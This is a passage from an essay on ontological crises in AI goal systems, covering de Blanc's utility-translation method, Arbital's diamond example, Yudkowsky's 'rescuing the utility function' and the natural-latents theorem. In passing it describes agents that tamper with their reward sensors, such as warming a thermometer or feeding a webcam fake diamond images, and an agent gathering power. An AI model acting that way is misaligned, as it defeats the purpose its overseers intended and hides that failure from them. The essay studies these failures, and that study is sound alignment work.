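Brown and Papineau advise philosophers to restate such questions without the indeterminate word. Here the question becomes whether an animal's interests deserve more priority because it has F or because it has N. Birch's birds provide a reason to choose F, since both they and humans could accept that choice, whereas choosing either side's neuronal mechanism would exclude the other side. But robots may also turn out to have F, and anyone who doubts that a robot could suffer will hesitate to choose it. These reasons are moral, and they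 would bear on how we should treat an octopus even if 'consciousness' had always determinately referred to N.

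## Goals stated in the terms of an abandoned theory

Someone who doubts that 'consciousness' has a definite referent can drop the word and ask in other terms how to treat an octopus. An artificial agent may have no other terms for its goal. If its programmers define the goal within one theory of the world and the agent later adopts a different theory, the definition may not apply to anything it now believes exists. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) named this situation an ontological crisis.

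### An agent that values a temperature

De Blanc considers agents that choose their actions by predicting the results. Such an agent has an ontology, here a model of the states the world can be in, and a utility function, which gives each state a number that is higher the more the agent prefers that state. If the agent replaces its ontology with a new one, it has a crisis, because its utility function gives no numbers to the new states. The agent can't plan for its goal until it has a utility function that does.

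His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a particular temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, and its new ontology might not include them at all.

Physicists went through the same change and could still identify temperature, because they had thermometers and did not depend on any definition in terms of atoms. The agent has only the definition, so its goal is like a term on a strict descriptive theory of reference.

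People can have ontological crises too. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God, and whose goals may then stop making sense. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a University of Tartu philosophy thesis, describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because of the Bible, and who might lose her faith but go on helping them out of common decency. But she has lost only her reason for the goal, since "the poor" still refers to the same people. Her wish to please God would be a closer parallel to the agent's goal.

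### Goals about inputs

Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. It receives a stream of observations and rewards, and tries to get as much reward as it can. A change in its theory of physics does not change which inputs are possible, so its goal stays well defined.

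De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may also try to manipulate whatever sends the signal. An agent that wants its thermometer to read 20 degrees could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI safety, makes the same point about an agent that wants its webcam to show diamonds, which could take control of the webcam and feed itself pictures of them.

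### Translating a utility function

De Blanc instead wants to translate the old utility function into the new ontology. His method applies to what he calls finite state models. At each step the agent acts, the world enters one of n hidden states, and the agent receives an observation. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model:

- For each action x there is a transition matrix Tˣ, with n rows and n columns. Each column stands for a current state and gives the probability of each possible next state.
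- There is one output matrix A, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each state. Each column gives the probabilities of the observations in that state.

The possible actions and observations depend on the agent's body, and he assumes that both ontologies share them. The method then has three steps:

1. Find a map φ that takes each new state to one or more old states. The map is stochastic, meaning that it can take a new state to old state 2 with probability 0.5 and to old state 3 with probability 0.5.
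2. Find a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, it need not exactly undo φ.
3. Use φ to define the new utility function U∘φ, which gives each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

To choose the maps, he asks how well each model can simulate the other. To predict what action x will do in a state of the new model, the agent could translate the state into the old ontology, apply the old transition matrix and translate the result back. This gives φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. Observations need no translation, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same should hold when the new model simulates the old one.

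He measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q).

It is zero when the distributions are the same, and large when Q gives a very low probability to something that P treats as likely. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹).

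The printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the two output terms. This must be a slip, since his text describes the terms given here and the matrix sizes in the printed products do not match.

φ depends only on how states lead to one another and to observations, not on their names. If two models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them state for state. Suppose an agent believes the phlogiston theory and wants to keep a room's air low in phlogiston. In its model, a burning candle adds phlogiston, an open window lets it out, and the candle goes out when the air is full of it. The agent then learns about oxygen, which the candle uses up and the window lets in. If both models have the same number of levels, φ will match "low in phlogiston" with "rich in oxygen", so the agent's goal will survive and it will go on opening windows, even though "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

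### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to step past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the others. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

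No grouping of the five cells into four reproduces the predictions exactly. *AI in a vat* (2025) uses a standard called bisimulation, under which two states are interchangeable if they make every observation equally likely and, after any action and observation, are equally likely to lead to each group of interchangeable states. The three middle cells look alike to the agent, but a step left reveals the left end only from cell 2, and a step right reveals the right end only from cell 4. All five cells therefore differ by this standard, so the method can only approximate the predictions.

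De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that improved the total. Different runs ended with different maps, and he reports the best of ten. The table shows his φ and the utilities it gives for his goal and for one he did not try, which is to stand on the old third cell. The last column gives the chance that translating a new cell into the old ontology and back returns the same cell.

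| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell | Chance of returning to the same cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first goal carries over exactly, and the agent walks to the new right end. Most people would give the same answer. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes descriptions of such crises for typically using examples where it is fairly obvious what humans would want.

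The second goal is less obvious. The old third cell was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, cell 4 is one step from the right end and cell 3 is two steps from the left. The method gives cell 4 the full utility and cell 3 about half. That is correct if the programmers chose the old cell because it was next to the right end, and wrong if they counted from the left. The utility function does not record which they did, and they had no reason to decide while both descriptions fitted the same cell. Brown and Papineau found the same gap in words such as 'star'.

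De Blanc's observation that the two maps come close to undoing each other is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. Translating cell 3 into the old ontology and back gives cell 2 with probability 0.360 and cell 4 with probability 0.355, both more likely than cell 3 itself.

The old model also predicts badly from cell 3. A step right should always lead to cell 4, but the translation treats the agent as being in old cell 2 or old cell 3, and a step right from old cell 3 reaches the end. So the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only about 0.36, and cell 5 about 0.50.

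### Whether the new utilities jump

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large ontologies. It does not yet cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors or motors change. It also treats an agent's uncertainty about which model is correct separately from its uncertainty about which state the world is in, and de Blanc suggests that treating them together might be better. Programmers could then give the agent a single model with utilities for only some of its states, and the agent would have to extend them to the rest.

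In an online discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one commenter called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because a change of ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc had written that he wanted to start discussion of the subject, not settle it. Even a rough algorithm can help with that, as the corridor example does by showing where the philosophical choice arises.

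A more technical criticism is that U∘φ may rise in jumps. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line with positions 0 to 9, where each position's utility is its number. It then finds that the line really has 100 positions, 0 to 99. If φ divides by ten and rounds down, positions 40 to 49 all have utility 4, and position 50 has utility 5. The agent gains no utility by moving from 40 to 49, although it presumably should prefer 49. Dividing by ten without rounding would make utility rise with every position.

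But φ is stochastic, so it does not have to round. It can map position 47 to old position 4 with probability 0.3 and to old position 5 with probability 0.7, which gives a utility of 4.7. Similarly, in the corridor, if the old cells had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new cells would get 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. The utility rises at every step, though by about twice as much near the ends as in the middle. So the method allows smooth utilities but does not guarantee them, and programmers who want even steps have to specify them separately.

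### An agent that cannot believe in nuclei

Another criticism is that an agent whose beliefs and goal share one ontology will never abandon it. Before seeing any evidence, such an agent gives a probability to each hypothesis it can consider. Evidence then moves probability between these hypotheses but can't add new ones. If they all use the old terms, the agent's utility function will always apply, but the agent will either become more and more confused or explain its evidence with stranger and stranger stories in those terms.

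De Blanc does not claim that every agent will have a crisis, though this is a fair objection to that idea. He expects that in practice programmers would give the agent many possible ontologies and translate its utility function into all of them before turning it on. Such an agent can change its mind about which ontology is right. Keeping to one ontology also does not solve the programmers' problem, because a utility function that always applies may still not lead the agent to do what they want.

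Arbital illustrates this with an agent meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, since diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. In the agent's model, atoms are basic objects with type numbers, and carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

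Suppose also that the agent can consider only universes made of such atoms. When experiments reveal protons and neutrons, it has no hypothesis in which these are real. The simplest hypothesis that fits its evidence is that an enormous computer, itself made of basic atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to its sensors. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. It is unclear what it would do, but there is no reason to expect it to produce any diamond in our universe.

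An agent that gives zero probability to nuclear universes behaves like one that believes in them but gives them all the same utility. So the first agent acts as if it cared only about diamond made of indivisible carbon atoms. Unlike chemists, it in effect treats indivisibility as part of the definition of an atom.

### Carbon by another description

We would want the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and to count diamond accordingly. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and had no formula for it, though others have proposed rules for choosing which things in the new theory should be given the old value.

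Even that conclusion involves a choice, because the agent must decide whether to count diamond made of carbon-14. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight, so it is heavier, though it forms the same bonds. Chemists class both as carbon because they define an element by its number of protons, but the agent's old goal did not mention protons or neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person when we want to know how much to care about chimpanzees. Once we describe minds by their parts, we have to decide how to value an animal that has only some of the parts of a human mind.

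The problem can arise without a revolution in physics. A realistic agent would represent a wing as a wing when designing an aeroplane, and use atoms only for tasks such as chemistry. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovered new physics, and its goal would then need rebinding too. The agent could ask its programmers what to do, but if its instructions define a programmer in terms of carbon atoms, it would first have to work out what now counts as a programmer.

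A commenter on the article thinks these difficulties come mostly from the choice of example, and that nobody should define a real goal by describing diamond in a fixed ontology. On this view, an agent that learned from experience what 'programmer' refers to could relearn it the same way under the new physics, or its belief about the referent might change along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter accepts that it is hard to make an agent care about things in the real world, but finds the diamond example a strange way to approach the problem.

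This reply resembles the causal theory of reference. It would stop the agent from dismissing all real diamond because its description of carbon was false. But it doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. An agent that learned about diamond from ordinary stones would have seen almost no carbon-14, so its samples would fit both 'six protons' and 'six protons and six neutrons'.

### Different kinds of crisis

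Pärnpuu argues that researchers have treated several problems of very different difficulty as one. Three of his five kinds of problem concern the level of detail in the agent's model, and the other two concern the context in which the agent acts.

| Kind | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules. | A bridge law, which pairs a term of the old theory with a term of the new one |
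| Multiple realisability | Several different brain states all turn out to be pain. | More evidence, and often an understanding of the theory |
| Incommensurability | The agent replaces Newton's physics with Einstein's. | An understanding of both theories, since no bridge law connects them |
| Environmental context | An agent that improves a city's economy learns how large the universe is. | A way to tell whether the larger setting matters to the original purpose |
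| Social context | A medical agent with a purely biological definition of a human being meets people with computer chips in their brains. | Evidence of how people now speak and behave |

The division is useful because it shows that some crises are easy to resolve. An agent that values heat and learns that heat is molecular motion needs only the bridge law. But the difficulty also depends on the goal. Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest kind of crisis, with Newton's and Einstein's theories as his example. An agent that has to keep a kilogram of iron in a box can still adopt Einstein's physics without trouble, because rest mass and relativistic mass barely differ at low speeds. An agent that has to maximise the mass of its iron must choose between them, since it could raise the relativistic mass by making the iron move faster. An agent that maximises something has a reason to look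 for unusual states where the candidate referents differ significantly.

Pärnpuu also varies the corridor. The agent moves left and right along the second row of a grid four cells wide, and its goal is to reach the right end. Then the top row turns out to have a fifth cell. The agent can still reach the end of its own row, but not the rightmost cell in the grid. Both descriptions had fit the right end, and Pärnpuu thinks it is not obvious what the agent would do.

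For changes of environment, Pärnpuu suggests that the agent simulate its success under the old and new models and keep the model that gives the better result. This works if the agent can measure success without using the categories that changed. In his example, an agent that writes text can compare its writing with human writing before and after it learns about punctuation. An agent that measures success within each model would do much worse, because it would have a reason to keep a false model that made its goal look easy. He accepts that a faulty measure might keep producing results without any sign of error.

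A slightly wrong translation could be more dangerous than a useless one. In a ranking that Pärnpuu reproduces, Stuart Armstrong rates a new utility function as most dangerous when it resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to detect. Armstrong rates a completely scrambled utility function that the agent cannot influence as low danger. That rating may be too low, since the agent might gather power on the small chance of finding a way to influence it.

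### Goals about things that do not exist

Pärnpuu treats some goals as faulty from the start. He imagines people in the Middle Ages who believe that witches cause disease. They build a machine to eradicate witches and measure its success by how much disease is left. The machine finds that killing witches doesn't reduce disease, and Pärnpuu doubts that anything could justify switching its target from witches to bacteria. But part of this goal survives because there is still disease to reduce, whereas a machine whose only goal was to get rid of witches would have nothing to do.

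De Blanc's method could not produce that conclusion. Suppose that in the old model some action can lead to a state w in which a witch is in the room. If no new state maps to w, then φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ gives w a probability of zero where T₀ˣ gives it a positive probability, and the divergence between them is infinite. So the best maps will always take some new state, perhaps one in which a harmless neighbour is in the room, to w with at least a small probability.

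A small probability does little to protect the neighbour. If the old utility of w was −1 and every other state had utility 0, a probability of 0.001 would give the neighbour's presence a utility of −0.001. An agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choices when all its utilities shrink by the same factor, so it would still try to drive the neighbour out.

Programmers could tell the agent to give up the goal if even the best maps fit badly. They would then have to specify how bad the fit must be, just as Lewis had to specify how close a near-realiser must come to satisfying the theory. An agent that gave up the goal would assign the same utility to every state, so it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

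## Which new thing should inherit the value of the old

An agent that can no longer apply its old goal has to work out what the goal's terms referred to and what it should want now. A theory of reference can help with the first question but may be a poor guide to the second.

### One goal, several instructions

Suppose programmers who believe Stahl's theory put an agent in charge of a storeroom and tell it to keep as much phlogiston in the room as possible. The room holds charcoal, lead, a bottle of hydrogen and a bottle of oxygen. While the agent shares the programmers' theory, it keeps flames away from the charcoal and the lead. Then it learns modern chemistry and tries to work out what 'phlogiston' refers to.

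| Account of reference | Referent of 'phlogiston' | What the agent should do if it pursues the referent |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive, on Lewis's definition | Nothing | No instruction, because all outcomes are equally good |
| Causal, on the critics' version ('whatever causes combustion') | Oxygen | Bring more oxygen into the room, for instance by roasting the lead in fresh air |
| Kitcher's, if the programmers followed Priestley's later usage | Hydrogen | Guard the hydrogen and ignore the charcoal |
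| Field's, if usage left both gases as candidates | Partly hydrogen, partly oxygen | Keep both bottles shut, but no instruction about trading one for the other |

Roasting adds oxygen to the lead, so an agent that took 'phlogiston' to mean oxygen would start doing what its programmers built it to prevent. Raatikainen would avoid this by saying that a description fixed the referent and that nothing fits the description, but then the agent would have no instruction to follow. A more lenient descriptive theory does not help. If electrons fit the description closely enough to count as the referent, the agent could satisfy its goal by filling the room with anything heavy, because it would contain many electrons.

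The programmers probably wanted none of this. If they were saving fuel for the winter, the agent should keep the charcoal dry and unburnt, even though no account identifies charcoal with phlogiston. So there can be a good answer about what the agent should want even when its old term refers to nothing. And if "phlogiston" did refer to oxygen, the programmers would have good reason to change the goal as soon as they found out.

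An agent whose goal refers to nothing may go on acting as before. Suppose it still gives Stahl's theory a one in a million chance of being true. If there is no phlogiston, every action serves its goal equally well, so only what its actions would do under Stahl's theory can affect its choice. If it has no other goals, it will therefore keep guarding the charcoal and lead, just as an agent built to get rid of witches would still drive out the neighbour. If it has other goals, they will usually outweigh such a small chance. Only an agent that gives Stahl's theory zero probability and has no other goals has no basis for choosing between actions.

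### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X. He models this rule on an old requirement in astronomy that a new theory of the heavens should still explain why the sun appears to rise. Likewise, if a warm summer was better than a cold winter before we adopted a new theory of what things consist of, it should still be better afterward.

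He asks us to imagine people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the outside world to be warm, so a warm coat would not satisfy them. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles, but these people feel no warmth when they picture particles jostling. Some despair because they conclude that heat does not exist and that what they felt was an illusion. Others rescue their utility function by deciding that heat is jostling particles, so the warm water they loved is as good as ever.

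Yudkowsky thinks that the people who despair have confused a discovery with a value judgement. Scientists discovered that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, but this doesn't show that only basic ingredients are worth wanting. Brown and Papineau similarly think that people can agree on all the facts about caloric and still choose whether to say that it exists. But in Yudkowsky's example the choice also affects what people do, since those who stop valuing heat will stop trying to produce it.

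Heat suits the rule because we can see how particles do everything that heat does. Fast particles knock into slow ones, so heat flows from hot things to cold ones, and molecules that move fast enough break the bonds that hold ice together. Yudkowsky also applies the rule to happiness and moral responsibility, where nobody can yet trace the connection so clearly. This is riskier, because the rule applies only if X consists of Y. Illusionists deny that pain, as philosophers usually conceive of it, consists of anything, so they could accept the rule and still say that it does not apply to pain. The rule therefore depends on an answer to the question about reference.

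He also suggests asking what you would value if you had always known the truth and nobody had told you to be upset by it. For example, someone who grew up knowing molecular physics would presumably still like summer.

### Why coherence does not decide

Yudkowsky compares three agents:

- a confused agent, which has feelings about warmth, has learned the physics, and knows that it has not reconciled them
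- an agent that has erased every feeling about warmth
- an agent that feels about disordered kinetic energy as people used to feel about warmth.

The confused agent wants to resolve its conflict, while the other two have no conflict and neither wants to become like the other. Yudkowsky therefore concedes that a desire for coherence cannot determine which of them the confused agent should become. Arguments for valuing heat would not persuade the agent without the feelings, just as arguments for valuing paperclips would not persuade most of us. But this does not give the confused agent a reason to give up warmth, since arguments for giving it up would equally fail to persuade the agent that values kinetic energy.

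He appeals instead to intuitions that the confused agent already has. It does not seem sensible to become an agent whose utility function is zero everywhere. People who stopped caring about warmth because it is not basic would, by the same reasoning, have to stop caring about nearly everything else, including friends and music, which also consist of parts.

This appeal works on people because they start out confused. They also cannot rewrite their own feelings, so someone who argues himself into giving up warmth may later come to value it again. An artificial agent may have only a formula and no intuitions to appeal to, in which case its programmers have to choose for it in advance. If they choose badly, the agent will see nothing to correct, because both ways of resolving the conflict are stable.

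### When one thing turns out to be two

The rule is less clear if X turns out to be two things. Yudkowsky supposes that people had valued both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers as warmth. By default, both would inherit the value. But discovering that they are different things might change how people feel about chillies, and he gives no rule for when it should.

Even if a fire's heat and a chilli's hotness both inherit the value, an agent that wants as much warmth as possible needs an exchange rate between them. Scientists measure the first in joules and the second by capsaicin content, and the old goal did not determine how many joules a milligram of capsaicin is worth. Capsaicin and high temperatures trigger the same receptor in our nerves, but an agent that valued whatever triggers it would be pursuing a sensation, and these people wanted the world itself to be warm.

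People who start with almost the same values can therefore end up far apart. Richard Ngo gives an example in *Science-informed normativity* (2022). Two people who think it wrong to coerce anyone come to believe that a mind consists of many subagents, or parts with their own aims. They have to decide whether it is coercion when one part of a person makes the others feel guilty. One decides that only coercing other people matters, while the other decides that inner coercion is also wrong and stops letting the moral part of his mind dominate the rest. Ngo assumes that the new view of the mind is an improvement, but it does not settle which of these values they should adopt.

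Stuart Armstrong calls the general task concept extrapolation. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that a car in a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change of ontology it may not be clear what to do. He still considers the task central to making AI safe.

### When nothing plays the old role

A commenter on Yudkowsky's article asked whether to bring lemonade to someone who wants orange juice when there is none. The answer depends on why they wanted the juice. Lemonade would do if they were thirsty, but not if they were short of potassium.

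In such cases, Yudkowsky goes back to the reason people valued the old thing. Suppose people believed in caloric and came to think that this fluid was what was good about warm things. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, he recommends that they drop the theory and return to the feeling about warmth that led them to it, rather than look for the thing most like caloric, perhaps electricity, or give up on warmth. Their feeling about warmth can then attach to kinetic energy.

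He treats faith in God in the same way. On the divine command theory, an act is good if God wants it. Someone who holds this theory and stops believing in God has three options:

1. Mourn the gap that God has left and find nothing good.
2. Look for whatever is closest to a God and take its wishes as the standard.
3. Give up the theory and ask what the moral feelings behind it should attach to in a world without God.

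Each option is coherent for someone who has fully adopted it. Yudkowsky expects most people to find the third option most appealing and the first least appealing.

Going back works only if the false belief came after the feeling. Yudkowsky imagines aliens with an inborn sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are therefore right. When they learn that she doesn't, they have no earlier feeling to return to. They might accept commands from a queen who merely knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows more. Going back is also unnecessary when the theory did not depend on a false belief. If Alice believes in private property and learns that her possessions consist of atoms, she can conclude that people can own atoms.

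Yudkowsky himself raises a more serious problem with going back, which is that some of our best principles may have grown out of factual mistakes. The Christian belief that God created souls equal helped turn people against slavery. If we discard every principle with a false belief in its history and start again from raw feelings, we may not arrive at equal rights a second time. But keeping every explicit theory we can may preserve a good deal of cruelty. Yudkowsky leaves open how much to keep.

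The agent in the storeroom can go back to the purpose behind its goal only if its programmers recorded why they wanted phlogiston. If they had left a note saying "fuel for the winter", the agent could give up on phlogiston and look after the charcoal.

### Concepts that are guaranteed to translate

Some concepts may survive a change of theory without needing a successor. According to *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), good concepts are easy to align across minds, while bad ones are fragile and people eventually discard them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about when one agent can be sure that a concept it uses is also in another agent's model.

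Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the observations by a hidden variable, which statisticians call a latent variable. Call Alice's variable A and Bob's variable B. A is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know A, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) P(X₂ | A).
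- **Redundancy.** We can work out A from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. So there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The theorem is that if A is a natural latent and B meets the mediation condition, then B determines A. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both of these equal A, so A is independent of itself given B, which means A can take only one value once B is known.

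Wentworth and Lorell also show that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's variable can therefore translate whatever Bob uses only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone and, by the same argument, from X₂ alone.

For more than two observations, the earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math* used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that we can recover the variable after leaving out any one observation. With two observations, the forms are the same because leaving one out leaves only the other.

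### A die of unknown bias

Alice watches 1,000 rolls of a die that may be loaded. Her hidden variable is the die's bias, the probability of each face. Let X₁ be the first 500 rolls and X₂ the last 500.

Suppose she begins by treating every possible bias as equally likely, so her probability of a six on any roll is 1/6, or about 0.167. If the first half contains 125 sixes, her probability of a six on any roll in the second half rises to (125 + 1)/(500 + 6), or about 0.249. The halves are therefore not independent for her. But if she had known the chance of every face from the start, including the 0.25 chance of a six, she would have learned nothing about the second half from the first. So the bias meets the mediation condition.

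It also meets the redundancy condition, at least roughly. If the true chance of a six is 0.25, about two thirds of sets of 500 rolls will give an estimate between 0.23 and 0.27, so Alice can use either half of her 1,000 rolls and get nearly the same answer. She would learn very little from a single roll, which is why two flips of a biased coin have no natural latent, even approximately. With the weaker form of redundancy, she could treat each roll as a separate observation, because ignoring one roll in 1,000 barely changes the estimate. Wentworth and Lorell prefer halves because their limit on the error grows with the number of observations.

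The total number of sixes is not a natural latent over the separate rolls, though it looks like a good substitute for the bias. The rolls are not independent given the total. If Alice knows that there were 250 sixes and counts 249 in 999 of the 1,000 rolls, she knows that the remaining roll was a six.

In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Bob predicts the same rolls with a large neural network in which nothing is labelled 'bias'. Suppose a researcher finds some quantities inside the network that make the two halves of the rolls independent. By the theorem, those quantities must approximately encode the bias, whatever else they encode.

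Wentworth and Lorell calculate the size of the error for a simpler case. Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results will almost always agree unless the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely, someone who sees one batch is left with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias is left with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about Carol's result.

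The main physical example is temperature. We can estimate the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any small region of it, and regions that are far enough apart are independent once we know the temperature. This helps de Blanc's agent with a goal about temperature. If the new physics makes the same predictions about the gas and explains how the gas's regions are related, then it contains temperature somewhere.

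### What the theorem assumes

The agents must agree exactly in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. They must also divide the observations the same way, and Bob's hidden variables must fully explain the connection between the two parts. The two conditions on the variables can hold approximately, as with the die.

Scientists often change theories because the new one makes different predictions, and the theorem covers only the predictions that the two theories share. Stahl's followers and Lavoisier disagreed about why metals gain weight, but they could agree about how candles and mice fare in a closed jar. Suppose a chemist could work out how phlogisticated the air in a jar was from either how soon a candle went out or how soon a mouse fainted, and the level of phlogiston fully explained the connection between the two times. Lavoisier's theory would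 then have to contain the same information, and it does, as the level of oxygen.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check that their work will carry over to theories nobody has thought of yet. Stanford asked for something similar, a way to tell, while scientists still hold a theory, which of its terms refer. But the jar shows that a measure can survive even if what it was supposed to measure does not exist. The theorem's guarantee that information will carry over is therefore less than Stanford wanted.

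The theorem seems secure, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* contains an independent proof of its main step. Some related results are less settled. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) reports that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error in a result that Lorell and Wentworth had published about two months earlier, and gives a new proof using a different measure of the distance between probability distributions. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood says that he and Gillen are still trying to prove that wherever a natural latent with some randomness exists, there is also one without randomness that is almost as good.

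### Why a translation does not settle the value

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* treats translation as only part of giving an AI human values. People care about things like friends and trees, which they represent by hidden variables in their own models of the world. An AI needs matching variables, and its goals must also depend on them in the right way. For example, if Alice has bet on sixes and Bob has bet against them, Bob can translate her variable perfectly and still want it to be low. Similarly, Yudkowsky's agent without feelings about warmth can measure temperature as well as anyone.

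A translation can also leave out distinctions that turn out to matter. The theorem implies that Bob's variable contains at least as much information as Alice's. An agent that carries its old goal over unchanged will be indifferent to any extra detail. For example, the agent that wanted diamonds would not care whether its diamonds were made of ordinary carbon or carbon-14 if its old concept did not distinguish them. Its programmers may want this, but the theorem does not show that they do.

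Finally, people value many things that are not natural latents. Alice may care only about whether the 700th roll was a six. She cannot recover that from the other rolls, and the theorem does not guarantee that Bob's hidden variable contains it. Many attachments are like this, because they are to one particular person or place.

### Whether values should survive

Small changes in ontology should produce nearly matching utility functions, as *What's a good ontology?* (2015) says in its summary of de Blanc's paper. It is less obvious that values should survive large changes, such as losing one's faith or becoming an illusionist about consciousness. One view is that these changes expose values that were never well founded.

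Some cases fit this view. European aristocrats once prized noble blood, which they believed carried the virtues of their ancestors, but nothing in blood does that. A duke who looked for the nearest thing to noble blood might start to prize certain stretches of his DNA, but it would be more sensible to conclude that there had never been anything to prize.

Yudkowsky can agree about the duke, whose value rested on a factual mistake. The people who loved warmth also falsely believed that heat was basic, but that was not why they loved warmth. So the crucial question is whether a false belief was someone's reason for valuing a thing or only part of how they described it, and people often cannot say which it was.

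William Gillis draws a more radical conclusion in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*. He is arguing against a common reading of Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which *General purpose intelligence* defends in a slightly narrower form. According to the thesis, an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent, so a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Gillis argues as follows:

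1. A mind that does pioneering science will go through ontological crises.
2. People survive such crises because they do not have one fixed utility function. Different moods and perspectives within a person each work through the news, and the person's values shift as these merge again.
3. If this is the only way to survive a crisis, any mind able to do science must be open to changes in its values.
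4. An AI would have to do pioneering science to become much more powerful very quickly.
5. So an AI that clung rigidly to making paperclips could not become that powerful, and one that could would probably drift towards some other goal first.

Gillis does not find this especially comforting, since the new goal might be just as alien and dangerous. If he is right, that would still be bad news for programmers who want an agent to keep a goal they chose carefully.

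The condition in the third step is the weak point. De Blanc described another way to survive a crisis: translating the utility function into many possible ontologies before turning the agent on. Goals about natural latents may need even less preparation. Human experience does not clearly support Gillis either. Physicists accepted quantum mechanics without losing their taste for music, so a change of ontology seems to disturb values only when it affects the things valued or the reasons for valuing them. Gillis gave solving protein folding as an example of pioneering science, but in 2020 the AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins very accurately without needing shifting values. AlphaFold was not an agent with goals in the world, however, so this counts only against the idea that such discoveries require a mind like ours.

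*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, makes a related argument about competition. It accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that we should not expect one to arise and last. Such an agent would have to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent through every change in its theory of physics, and continually translate between that theory and pieces of bent wire. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have to do this extra work.

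Keeping a concept of paperclips may take little extra work, since an agent that has to predict what happens in offices needs one anyway. Borderline cases are harder, because an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will look for whatever takes the fewest resources to make and still counts as one. It would have to decide whether a clip too small to hold paper counts, and a natural latent learned from ordinary paperclips might not settle this.

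The essay lists some observations that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable AI models keeping their training goals through major changes of ontology, or agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating agents that pursue intelligence. Researchers could test for the first on a small scale with something like de Blanc's corridor, but to tell whether the goal had changed, they would need to know whether the agent had been counting cells from the left or the right.
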